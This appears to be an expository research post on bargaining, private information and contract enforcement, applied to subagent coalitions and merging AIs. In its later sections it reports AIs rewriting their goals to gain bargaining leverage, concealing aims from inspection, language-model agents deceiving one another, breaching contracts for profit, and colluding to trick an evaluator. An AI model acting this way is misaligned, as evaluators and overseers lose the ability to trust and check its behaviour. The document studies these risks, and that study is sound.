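- Honesty: each side does best on average by telling the truth if the other does.
- Voluntary participation: nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part.
- No subsidy: the seller receives only what the buyer pays.
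- Efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem assumes that the object's value to the seller and its value to the buyer are independent, that each could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and that the two ranges overlap. It also assumes that both care only about their average gain in money. Under these assumptions, swapping the roles of buyer and seller no longer helps.

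The proof adds up the gains that the buyer and seller must receive to report honestly. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under an efficient procedure, a seller with cost c sells with probability 1 − c. A seller whose cost is slightly lower could report c, receive the same payments, and save the difference each time he sold. To keep him honest, the procedure must give him at least that much more than it gives the seller with cost c. Adding up these amounts from a cost of 1 down to c gives the seller a gain of at least (1 − c)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible costs. By the same reasoning, the buyer must gain at least 1/6 on average. But the trades create an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

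*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere 2000) reaches the same conclusion from a procedure in which the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Each then gets the whole gain from trade and has no reason to lie, but someone has to cover the difference between the two payments. An entry fee can't cover it, because a seller with a cost of 1 or a buyer with a value of 0 expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay.

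The difficulty disappears if everyone knows that there is a gain from trading. If the seller's cost is known to be at most 0.4 and the buyer's value at least 0.6, they can always trade at 0.5 without reporting anything. David and John are in this position if each knows how the other ranks the toppings. The original contract doesn't change how often they get anchovy, so both gain however strongly they feel about anchovy, and no other waiver probabilities would be better for both. Wentworth and Lorell's argument can therefore hold even if the strength of the members' preferences is unknown. But if John doesn't know whether David prefers pepperoni to mushroom, he no longer knows that both would gain.

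### Walking away from a known gain

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple way of trading under these conditions. The buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

When costs and values are uniform between 0 and 1, in one equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of his cost plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two thirds of her value plus 1/12. They trade only if her value exceeds his cost by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. On average the pair gains 9/64, which is 84% of the 1/6 they would gain by trading whenever her value exceeded his cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary,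 unsubsidized procedure does better in this case.

The lost trades are small but common. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that with probability 7/32 the offers reveal a gain that the pair must then forgo, which is nearly half of all the cases in which there is a gain. If the two expected to ignore the rule and trade anyway, they would make different offers. More time doesn't remove the loss either. If both discount the future at the same rate, delaying a trade reduces its expected value just as a chance of no trade does, so the same limit applies to any sequence of offers and counteroffers.

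People seem to bargain roughly as the theory predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants bargained for 50 rounds and made offers that agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium.

Private information also reduces the profit of the broker whom Wentworth and Lorell imagine growing rich by arranging missing deals. If the buyer and seller can trade only through a broker who doesn't know their values, the broker earns most by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. In the uniform case, half of the possible gain from trade is then lost, and the broker earns a quarter of the possible gain. A missing deal is therefore worth much less to the broker than to the buyer and seller who could share the gain.

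### What the best honest procedure maximizes

The best procedure in the uniform case follows a rule that looks like maximizing a sum. If it lets a seller with cost c trade more often, every seller with a lower cost has more to gain by claiming to have cost c, and the procedure must pay all of them more to report honestly. It therefore treats the seller's cost as c + c/3 and, for the same reason, the buyer's value v as v − (1 − v)/3. They trade if the adjusted value is higher than the adjusted cost, which happens when v − c is more than 1/4.

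Myerson (1982), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, generalizes this idea with what he calls virtual utility, which exaggerates how a person's preferences differ from those of anyone who might want to impersonate them. If an honest procedure is one that no other honest procedure could improve on for everyone, its results always maximize the sum of the members' virtual utilities.

In an example from Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, only the seller knows whether his goods are high or low quality. He would accept $40 a unit for high-quality goods and $20 for low-quality ones. Under one efficient plan, he sells all of his goods at $30 if they are low quality, but only a third of them, at $50, if they are high quality. A seller with low-quality goods makes $10 a unit if he is honest. If he lied, he would make the same total profit, earning $30 a unit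 on a third of his stock. Under this plan, the seller's minimum price for high-quality goods counts as $50 instead of $40, so selling the other two thirds would add no further gain.

Private information changes what a coalition maximizes. In the uniform case, a seller with a cost of 0.4 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 refuse to trade. If each had known the other's figure to within 0.1 from the start, they could have agreed on a price of 0.5. Their preferences are the same in both cases, but their choice also depends on what each thinks the other might want. Someone who knew only their actual utilities couldn't explain both choices as maximizing the total.

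The frontier argument still applies to the choice of procedure. A lottery between two honest procedures is also honest if the subagents report before the draw, or if the draw doesn't affect what they should report. The set of expected utilities that honest procedures can achieve is therefore convex. If the subagents choose a procedure before they learn their own values, an undominated choice maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities over that set. The individual decisions made under the procedure need not maximize the same sum.

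### Many members and shared ownership

Unanimous consent gets harder to reach as a group grows. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that everyone must approve, where each member's value for "yes" is private and independent of the others'. Under mild conditions, the probability that the group approves when it should falls to zero as the number of members rises.

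Suppose a project would earn a developer $17,000 per home, and each homeowner would lose either $10,000 or $20,000, with equal probability. With a thousand homes, the average loss will be close to $15,000, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But one homeowner's report hardly affects whether the project goes ahead, so someone who would lose $10,000 can claim $20,000 at almost no risk. To get honest reports, the developer would have to pay nearly $20,000 for every home, which is more than the project earns. Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which approval becomes less likely as the number of people grows, even though everyone knows the project is efficient.

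In a market, adding participants has the opposite effect, because a trader who asks too much loses the sale to someone else. In one model that Ausubel and colleagues describe, doubling the number of buyers and sellers roughly halves how much each misreports and cuts the resulting loss to about a quarter. A large coalition in which any member can block a deal has no such competition to limit misreporting.

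Whether an efficient procedure exists also depends on how ownership is divided. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) examines how partners can give all of a shared asset to whoever values it most, assuming that their values are independent and come from the same distribution. If one partner owns everything, no honest, voluntary and unsubsidized procedure is efficient. If all own equal shares, one always exists. With two partners and uniformly distributed values, one exists as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%.

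A sole owner can only sell, so he wants to overstate what the asset is worth to him. A half-owner doesn't know whether he will buy or sell. Overstating helps him if he sells and hurts him if he buys, and for someone with a middling value the two effects cancel out. The procedure can therefore get everyone to report honestly with smaller payments.

For two equal partners, Cramton and colleagues' procedure is an auction in which the higher bidder gets the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, each partner's best bid is half the square of their value. With values of 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, so the first partner pays 0.24 for the second partner's half, which is worth 0.4 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Some partners regret the result afterwards, but when they bid, each expects to do better than by keeping half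 the asset. The expected gain is smallest, at 1/24, for a partner with a value of 0.5.

Subagents with vetoes are more like the homeowners than the partners, because each controls something the others need and knows which way to exaggerate. Subagents that share a budget of time or money are closer to the partners if none of them controls most of it. Belonging to one organization does not by itself remove the problem. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* describes divisions of a firm that sell to each other at internal prices, where some participants know the supplier's costs or the customer's benefits better than others do.

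The comparison with partners is also limited because partners can pay each other in money that everyone values at a constant rate, whereas David and John can offer only concessions, whose worth may also be private. Equal shares may not be enough if one partner's information affects what the asset is worth to another. Moldovanu's survey *How to Dissolve a Partnership* finds that unequal information is a major obstacle in that case.

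Other departures from the standard model make honesty easier. According to Ausubel and colleagues, efficient trade may be possible when the parties' values are correlated, as they could well be for subagents with a common origin. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility also depends on people valuing money at a constant rate. Two parties can trade efficiently despite substantial private information if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. So the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is a strong reason to expect losses, but it doesn't prove that every coalition with private information must have them.

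### Can AIs check what the other one wants?

Richard Ngo raised the same concern about AIs that merge by adding up their utility functions. One AI might say that it deserves more cake because it gets very angry without cake. If the other asks for proof, the first might find it worthwhile to change itself to make the claim true.

Inspection may not solve this, because a subagent could change what it wants before it is inspected. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, each has utility equal to the square root of their share, and they get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them half. Alice gains nothing by doubling the utilities she reports, because that doesn't change which division has the highest product of utilities. But if she claims that her utility is proportional to her share, the solution gives her two thirds. If she rewrites herself to value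 cake that way, Bob can read her code and confirm the claim, and she still gets two thirds, which is better than half by her original utility function too. The drawback is that the new Alice, or the merged agent acting for her, will accept gambles that the old Alice would have refused.

Wei Dai, who has written about how AIs might merge, agreed that a merger shouldn't rely on what an AI reports or even on an accurate reading of its current utility function. The two sides should instead try to establish what each AI originally wanted, perhaps from records of its training. Dai thought a superintelligent AI could probably guess this well from history and simulations, which would make lying much less of a problem.

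Ngo doubted this, because an AI's rivals may be as capable as it is, and they put more effort into deception as it puts more into detection. Old behaviour is also hard to interpret, because an AI that seemed to have bad goals when it was weaker may have sincerely changed or may have become better at hiding them. Ngo also thought having goals others can read matters more for merging than having a utility function. Companies, for example, merge fairly easily because "maximize shareholder value" is close to an explicit goal.

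I think Dai identifies the right thing to verify, but historical evidence would have to be very good to remove the incentive to lie. In the uniform trading case, any remaining doubt about whether trading would produce a gain causes some loss, though a small doubt may cause only a small loss.

Another commenter suggested that AIs could learn to reveal their internals verifiably if the other side did the same. As a precedent, the commenter cited the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off the radar, those spies could report that no attack was coming.

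### Disclosure with conditions attached

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) work out when such an arrangement restores efficiency. They start with a case where the ability to prove the truth is not enough. Country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2 without knowing how strong country 2's army is. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could then attack.

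Suppose war would give country 2 an expected 0.6 of the territory's value if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, after losses from fighting. Country 1 would get 0.2 if country 2 is strong and 0.6 if it is weak. If country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 0.2 and risk a war. A strong country 2 could prove its strength, but country 1 would then offer it only 0.6, which is no better than fighting, and would also learn where to attack. So a strong country 2 keeps its strength secret, and they fight.

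Now suppose each side can commit to a rule that depends on the other side's rule. Country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1's rule commits it not to attack the weak point and to offer 0.7 if the army proves strong. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove more generally that rules like these let the players reach any achievable result that gives each player, whatever their private information, at least what they could expect if the others punished them. This includes efficient results that the honesty condition would otherwise rule out. Players who follow the rules share their private information only with one another, so they can punish a deviator without revealing that information to it.

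If each side waits for the other to disclose first, neither will. In a version for computer programs, each program simulates the others and discloses if they would disclose to it. To keep the simulations from going on forever, the programs sometimes cooperate without checking. A shared random signal ensures that they all do this together. A program can exploit this by cheating, but if the chance of cooperating unconditionally is 1% at each step, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

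The theorem assumes that an AI can show that the code it shares controls what it does, and that it can share this code without revealing secrets it means to disclose only conditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the AIs inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out forbidden information. They acknowledge that, when they wrote, institutions and AI systems lacked the necessary transparency and ability to make commitments, and that AIs from different developers might not be able to read each other's commitments. The players must also agree on which efficient result to aim for.

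The model also assumes that each player's preferences are fixed before the game begins. Bob can verify that Alice now values cake in proportion to her share, but nothing in the model stops her from rewriting herself beforehand. A rule that made disclosure depend on her original preferences would need the kind of historical evidence that Dai and Ngo disagree about.

Partial disclosure can mislead even when everything disclosed is true. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A moves first and picks the option with the best guaranteed payoff. Without any information, A goes right and player B gets 2. If B truthfully commits to a particular reply to A going left, A's guaranteed payoff from that move rises, so A goes left and B gets 3. B can choose which truths to reveal based on how A will respond. Access to another agent's code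 may not prevent deception either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents that could inspect each other's programs showed both cooperation and deception.

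## Commitment and enforcement

Even if subagents know each other's goals exactly, one of them may do better by breaking a deal once it learns the outcome. In the lifeboat example, both castaways prefer drawing lots to fighting, but whoever loses the draw has no reason to stay behind. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that this is the real obstacle in disputes over indivisible goods. Two states can always replace a war with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would and destroys nothing. Both prefer the lottery, but the loser can still go to war after the draw.

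Powell also doubts that private information explains long wars, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

### When the next turn is incentive enough

Sometimes a deal enforces itself because the members will need each other again. In the two-decision example, if two subagents give way to each other, each subagent's payoff alternates between 2 and 0. If they settle each decision separately, it alternates between 1 and 0.5. Suppose the two decisions alternate forever and both subagents have discount factor δ. Suppose also that if either refuses to give way, they go back to settling each decision separately, starting with the current one.

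The member whose turn it is to receive 0 can keep the deal and get 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, or refuse and get 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and so on. Both sequences repeat every two periods, so it only has to compare the first two. It keeps the deal if 2δ is at least 0.5 + δ, that is, if δ is at least 1/2. The other member is about to receive 2 and has no reason to refuse.

The members need more patience if a fair coin picks the decision each period. Whoever receives 0 gives up 0.5 today to gain an average of 0.25 in every later period, which is worthwhile only if δ is at least 2/3. If both know which decision will be the last, the deal fails at any δ. Nobody gives way in the last decision, so nobody can expect repayment for giving way in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier decision.

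Now suppose the discount factor δ is 0.4, the decisions alternate, and a coin toss determines who receives 2 first. Before the toss, each member expects a total of 1.67 with the deal and 1.25 without it, so both want to sign. After the toss, the loser expects 0.95 from keeping the deal and 1.07 from refusing, so the loser would rather refuse. A smaller concession wouldn't help, because each unit the loser gives up now returns two units a period later, which are worth only 0.8 units now.

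A harsher penalty could help keep the deal going. If a refusal ended all agreement between the two members, the one who refused would get 0.5 once and then nothing, so a δ of 0.24 would be enough. But after a refusal both would want to start bargaining again, which makes the threat hard to believe.

### Unexploitable but inefficient

A theorem in Nau and McCardle's *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990) shows why a coalition whose members can't enforce a deal themselves may not become efficient, even if outsiders take the money it wastes.

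Nau and McCardle imagine an observer who bets with the players of a game. A player who chooses one strategy over another should accept a small bet that pays the difference between what the chosen strategy earns and what the other would have earned. The observer can combine bets with several players. An outcome of the game is jointly coherent if no combination of bets makes the observer money in that outcome without risking a loss in any other. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows a random recommendation, which may be correlated with the other players' recommendations, and nobody gains by ignoring theirs if the others follow theirs.

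Some coin tosses are self-enforcing in this sense. The cover of Nau's *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (2025) illustrates a game in which a man prefers a boxing match and a woman prefers the ballet, but both would rather go together than separately. If they toss a coin to decide, the loser still wants to follow the result because the alternative is going alone, whereas the loser of the lifeboat draw has no such reason to comply.

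The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which no signal helps. Each player can cooperate or defect, with payoffs such as these (the first player's are listed first):

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Anyone told to cooperate would therefore ignore the advice, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. The bets lead to the same conclusion, because a player who cooperates has implicitly accepted a bet that loses 1 whatever the other player does. The observer can therefore collect 1 from every cooperator without risk. Mutual defection is the only outcome safe from this exploitation, but it is dominated by mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 instead of 1.

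The theorem assumes that choosing a strategy reveals a willingness to bet on it. Members who cooperate because a contract binds them have shown no such willingness, since they weren't free to defect. The result therefore applies to coalitions that cannot bind their members.

*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) shows that when people trade goods and money, an outsider has no chance of a riskless profit exactly when the allocation is Pareto optimal, judging by the preferences people have stated. If Alice has a pepper that Bob values more than she does, the outsider can buy it from her, sell it to him and keep the difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outsider can bet on whether a player will cooperate but can't buy cooperation from one player and deliver it to the other. The broker whom Wentworth and Lorell expect to get rich by arranging missing deals therefore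 needs promises that somebody can enforce. Even in a market, Nau notes in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, an inefficient allocation offers a riskless profit only if people know about it and transaction costs are low.

Avoiding exploitation doesn't require complete preferences either. Nau and McCardle deliberately leave completeness out of their axioms. Adding it for beliefs doesn't change which outcomes are jointly coherent, but the players must then agree on exactly which correlated equilibrium they are playing, even where this doesn't affect what they do. This extra agreement protects them only from bets that exploit inconsistencies in their stated probabilities.

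### Members whose power is changing

Repetition may not save a deal if one member is growing stronger. Powell gives a condition under which bargaining must fail even though everyone knows everything. Let B be the total value of what two parties have to share, now and in the future. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each could secure by using its power today, and let M₁′ be what the first party could secure next period. Using power wastes some of the total. Bargaining fails if

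δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side measures how fast the first party's power is growing, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting.

For example, suppose two subagents share one unit of computing time per period forever and have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. Either can start a fight for permanent control, but fighting destroys 20% of the stream. The first subagent would win with probability 0.3 today and 0.7 from next period on.

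| Course of action | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Fight today | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Always split the time 35 to 65 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Fight next period (valued at that time) | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Both prefer the split to fighting today. But next period the first subagent could get 5.6 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 3.5. The most it can credibly offer the second subagent now is all of today's time, worth 1, plus whatever remains next period after the first takes 5.6. That comes to 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, which is less than the 5.6 the second subagent can get by fighting now. In Powell's condition, the left side is 2.64 and the right side is 2.

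The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the first subagent's chance of winning rose by only 0.1 per period, the left side would never exceed 0.48, and the condition would no longer rule out a peaceful deal. Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) proves more generally that every equilibrium is inefficient when the parties' relative power changes quickly and by a large amount.

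The example follows a model of preventive war that James Fearon published in 1995. Fearon also described two other commitment problems, which Powell explains in the same way. If there is an advantage in striking first, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike, so waiting shifts power. A state may also have to concede something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. In a later model, Fearon found that a series of such concessions need not cause a war if each changes the balance only slightly, because the weaker state never has enough reason to fight. Powell showed that a sudden jump in power, such as the loss of a mountain pass, can end this peaceful sequence. For subagents, giving up a veto over pizza toppings would probably shift power only slightly, but giving up a veto over who may rewrite the contract could shift it suddenly, as losing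 the pass does.

Daron Acemoglu applied this reasoning to governments in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). He argued that whoever controls the state cannot credibly promise not to use that control later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise the way a court can enforce a contract between a farmer and a cattle-raiser. This is his objection to a political version of the Coase theorem, which would imply that, without transaction costs, people agree on efficient policies whoever holds power.

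Giving up some power can make a promise credible. In the computing-time example, suppose the first subagent could limit its future chance of winning to 0.6. It could then offer the second subagent up to 5.68, enough to prevent the fight, and would end up with about 4.3 instead of 2.4. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment with people, found that more opportunities to commit led to better results for the group. This held when only some players had those opportunities, and even when using them required redistributing power.

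Members may also want to renegotiate the contracts that handle disagreement about beliefs or patience, because these contracts change the members' weights over time. Suppose Alice and Bob, who make different forecasts of rain, receive a cake every day that can't be cut. After three rainy days, Alice has so much more weight that the contract gives Bob no cake until there have been as many dry days as rainy ones. If he could start again with equal weights, he would have an 80% chance of getting tomorrow's cake, by his own forecast. If he can still veto each day's decision, he can demand a new contract. An impatient member whose weight keeps shrinking has the same motive.

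Enforcement depends on whether control changes along with the weights. A self-enforcing contract must give each member, at every later date, at least as much as that member could then get by breaking it. A subagent that loses weight but keeps its veto can reopen the deal, which it couldn't do if it had lost control as well.

### Programs that read each other's code

Members can sometimes create the missing commitment by showing each other how they will decide. In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

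The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If two players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they both cooperate, and a player who switches to a program that defects gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2. But CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code, as Levine notes in the survey *Math for AI Safety* (2026).

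FairBot avoids this by cooperating if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let φ be the sentence "both programs cooperate". The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that if φ has a proof, the programs will find the proofs they need and cooperate, which makes φ true. By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ", they also prove φ. So φ has a proof, and both programs cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the axioms prove only true statements about what the programs do.

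Real programs can't search for proofs for ever, so a bounded version called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") considers only proofs up to some length k. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, but according to Levine, how large it must be is still an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the bounded theory in the proof-checking language Lean. It also proves what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. This had been an open question. Some of the paper's other results still depend on unanswered questions about proof length.

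A player who submits DupocBot no longer does better by defecting, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium of the game between programs. The observer who profited from cooperators therefore no longer has a riskless bet. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes an efficient deal enforceable but doesn't ensure that the members choose it.

Subagents may also be able to read only part of each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' extension, a program receives a belief about which program it faces, based for example on questioning the other program or knowing that both come from the same model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could sustain. It also increased cooperation under replicator dynamics, where strategies that earn more become more common. Duclaux and colleagues see this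 partly as a danger, because AI agents meant to check each other's work could use the same transparency to collude.

### Building a successor together

Reading another agent's code is useful only if the agent actually runs that code. Tim Freeman proposed a way to guarantee this, which Wei Dai developed under the name secure joint construction. Suppose agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs certain code. A and B together watch a new agent being built to run that code, and A then hands over all its resources to the new agent and shuts down.

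Two AIs could merge by the same method. They would build one successor that maximizes an agreed weighted sum of their utilities, give it everything they have, and shut down. This removes the coin-toss problem, because the loser no longer exists and so cannot break its promise. It also partly answers Ngo's worry about a couple in which one partner becomes a dictator, since neither AI has to trust the other to rule.

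Ngo replied that the method works only if each AI's code contains an explicit utility function. If the code is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the builders can copy it exactly and still not know what to put in the sum. One answer is that the AIs don't need to write their utilities out. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode them and have the successor maximize a weighted average of the outputs. That might work if those parts are separable, but nothing guarantees that they are. (Joint construction also can't show whether an AI changed its goals beforehand to get better terms.)

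The handover also needs some protection. If A transfers its resources first, B can keep its own, and either side may have resources the other doesn't know about. They could transfer a little at a time, but this again shifts power between them, and Powell's reasoning implies that the process is safest when no single step is too large.

### A deal fixed from outside

Evolution, a training process or a designer can also fix the deal so that the subagents cannot reopen it. This is the most defensible reading of Wentworth and Lorell's argument about short-sighted traders, and fixing the deal this way also solves the enforcement problem. If a designer removes John's veto on anchovy, for example, John cannot later use it to break the deal.

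The parts of an organism have evolved to mostly survive or die together, so they have little to gain by cheating each other. The fates of separate animals in a group are less closely tied, so the group needs more enforcement to act as one agent.

But a deal fixed from outside serves the subagents only if it is chosen for that purpose. Evolution selects for fitness and training selects for performance on its objective, and either criterion may differ from any weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. Further training can also change how much influence each subagent has. Subagents that foresee this would have the same reason to act early as the second subagent in the computing-time example.

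### Contracts between artificial agents

Researchers have tested contracts between artificial agents, at first with automatic enforcement. One of the cooperation mechanisms in *CoopEval* (2026) is a common form of contract in which each player commits to sharing some of what it gains when another player cooperates. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above must pay the other 1.5 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 2. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the cooperator also gets 1.5, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

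Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave learning agents binding contracts of this kind in *Get It in Writing* (2022). They proved that if the agents can observe the whole state of the game and have a rich enough choice of contracts, the equilibria maximize the agents' total reward. Their result supports the view that enforceable contracts lead to efficiency, but they assume that the contracts will be enforced.

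*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents based on language models keep agreements that nobody enforces. A customer and a supplier negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks in which prices varied, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. Agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, which raised their profits. They continued to break them when the contracts became easier to fulfil.

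When Sajja and colleagues instructed the agents not to break contracts, or told them about institutional incentives to comply, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of episodes, but the agents also earned significantly less. The agents could comply but mostly did so only when given a reason. The theory predicts this behavior for members who expect no later dealings, though the models may also have just been following the prompt in both cases.

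Negotiation was also difficult. In one highly uncertain environment, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple negotiating rule did better than the models. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares contracts written in forms ranging from natural language to code, which can give an outside authority a clear record of what to enforce. The agents it tested performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

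AI agents have also cooperated without a contract. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Doing so would seem irrational for an agent that cared only about its own run, but these agents may have shared a goal. If so, they had no conflict for a contract to settle, and their cooperation is poor evidence about subagents with different goals.

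## Contracts that cannot cover every event

David and John's contract ranks five toppings, but if the shop adds pineapple, the contract does not cover it. A complete contract would have to rank every pizza that anyone might offer them. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives three reasons why people write incomplete contracts. Whoever enforces the contract may be unable to check some facts, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe some events, and writing a term for every event may cost too much.

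### The right to decide about what is missing

In the summer of 1983, the economists Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman were asking why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. As Hart recalls in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), they realized that when a contract is incomplete, someone must have the right to decide what it leaves out. They called this the residual control right and identified it with ownership. The owner of a mine, for example, may do anything with it that no contract rules out. Grossman and Hart published a model of the idea in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990.

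Hart's example is a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, because high-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't exclude it. The two firms can renegotiate, but the mine can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. Economists call this hold-up. A power company that expects hold-up may build between several mines instead, despite higher transport costs.

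Suppose Alice can spend 6 to create something worth 10 that her contract with Bob doesn't mention, and that neither can use it without the other's consent. As with the cost of preparing for a bargain, she would already have spent the 6 when they negotiated, so they would split the whole 10 equally. Her 5 would be less than she spent, so she doesn't invest, and the pair loses a joint gain of 4. They would always agree to use whatever she had made, so the loss comes from her decision not to invest rather than from a failure to reach a deal.

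If Alice has the right to decide about anything the contract leaves out, she can use the result without asking Bob. She would get all 10, so she makes the investment. But suppose Bob can also spend 4 to create something worth 7, and both projects need the same equipment, which only one person can control. The other person has to bargain for permission and gets only half the value of their own project.

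| Who decides | Alice invests | Bob invests | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must consent | No | No | 0 |
| Alice | Yes | No | 4 |
| Bob | No | Yes | 3 |

Alice should have control because her investment gains more, but the pair then loses the 3 that Bob's investment would have gained. Similarly, if the power plant buys the mine, it can safely build next door, but the mine's manager has less reason to think of improvements because the new owner can demand a share of the benefit. The pair does worst when each member has a veto, because each can then hold up the other.

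Alice and Bob could avoid the problem with a contract that required the investment. Bob could pay Alice 3 in advance, and each would end up 2 ahead. That works only if someone can check that she made the investment. Hart argues that a contract may be able to specify where the plant stands, but perhaps not whether it installs a boiler that suits this mine's coal. Control also helps little against someone irreplaceable. If only the present manager can run the mine, then even after the plant buys it, she can demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal.

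### Contracts written in payoffs

In Hart's example, the power plant's owner cannot describe the ash problem in advance but can foresee that some such problem will cost money. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who can foresee this much may not need to describe the event in advance, because they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

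In the hold-up example, Alice and Bob could agree that she will later name an improvement, which he can take for 9 or refuse at no cost. If the improvement is worth 10 to him, he takes it. Alice earns 9 − 6 = 3 and Bob earns 1, and she can pay him 1 at signing to make their gains equal. She invests, although the contract doesn't describe the improvement.

Maskin and Tirole prove a general version of this, known as the irrelevance theorem. In their procedure, once the event has happened, one party states which actions are possible and what each would be worth to both parties. The other party can challenge the statement, and penalties make it unprofitable to lie or to challenge a true statement. If the parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they do as well as they would if they could describe every event in advance.

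The theorem has an exception for facts that no longer affect what anyone wants. Suppose a worker's product comes out blue if he worked and red if he shirked, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentioned colour could pay him only for blue products and protect him from bad luck with their quality. If nobody thought of colour beforehand, no later procedure can get the parties to reveal it, because they have no reason to answer differently for a blue product than for a red one. However, Maskin and Tirole note that almost none of the incomplete-contract models they knew of depended on such facts.

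### Renegotiation, complexity and small doubts

The contract with a price of 9 fails if Alice and Bob can reopen it. Bob refuses the improvement and then proposes a new bargain. They split the 10 equally, so he gets 5 instead of 1. Alice foresees this and doesn't invest.

Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties should be able to rule out renegotiation. They could register their contract publicly and add a clause under which anyone who reveals a second contract collects a large penalty from the other party. Each would then have a reason to reveal any new deal. Subagents could also rule out renegotiation by handing everything over to a successor they build together, or a designer could rule it out by fixing their terms.

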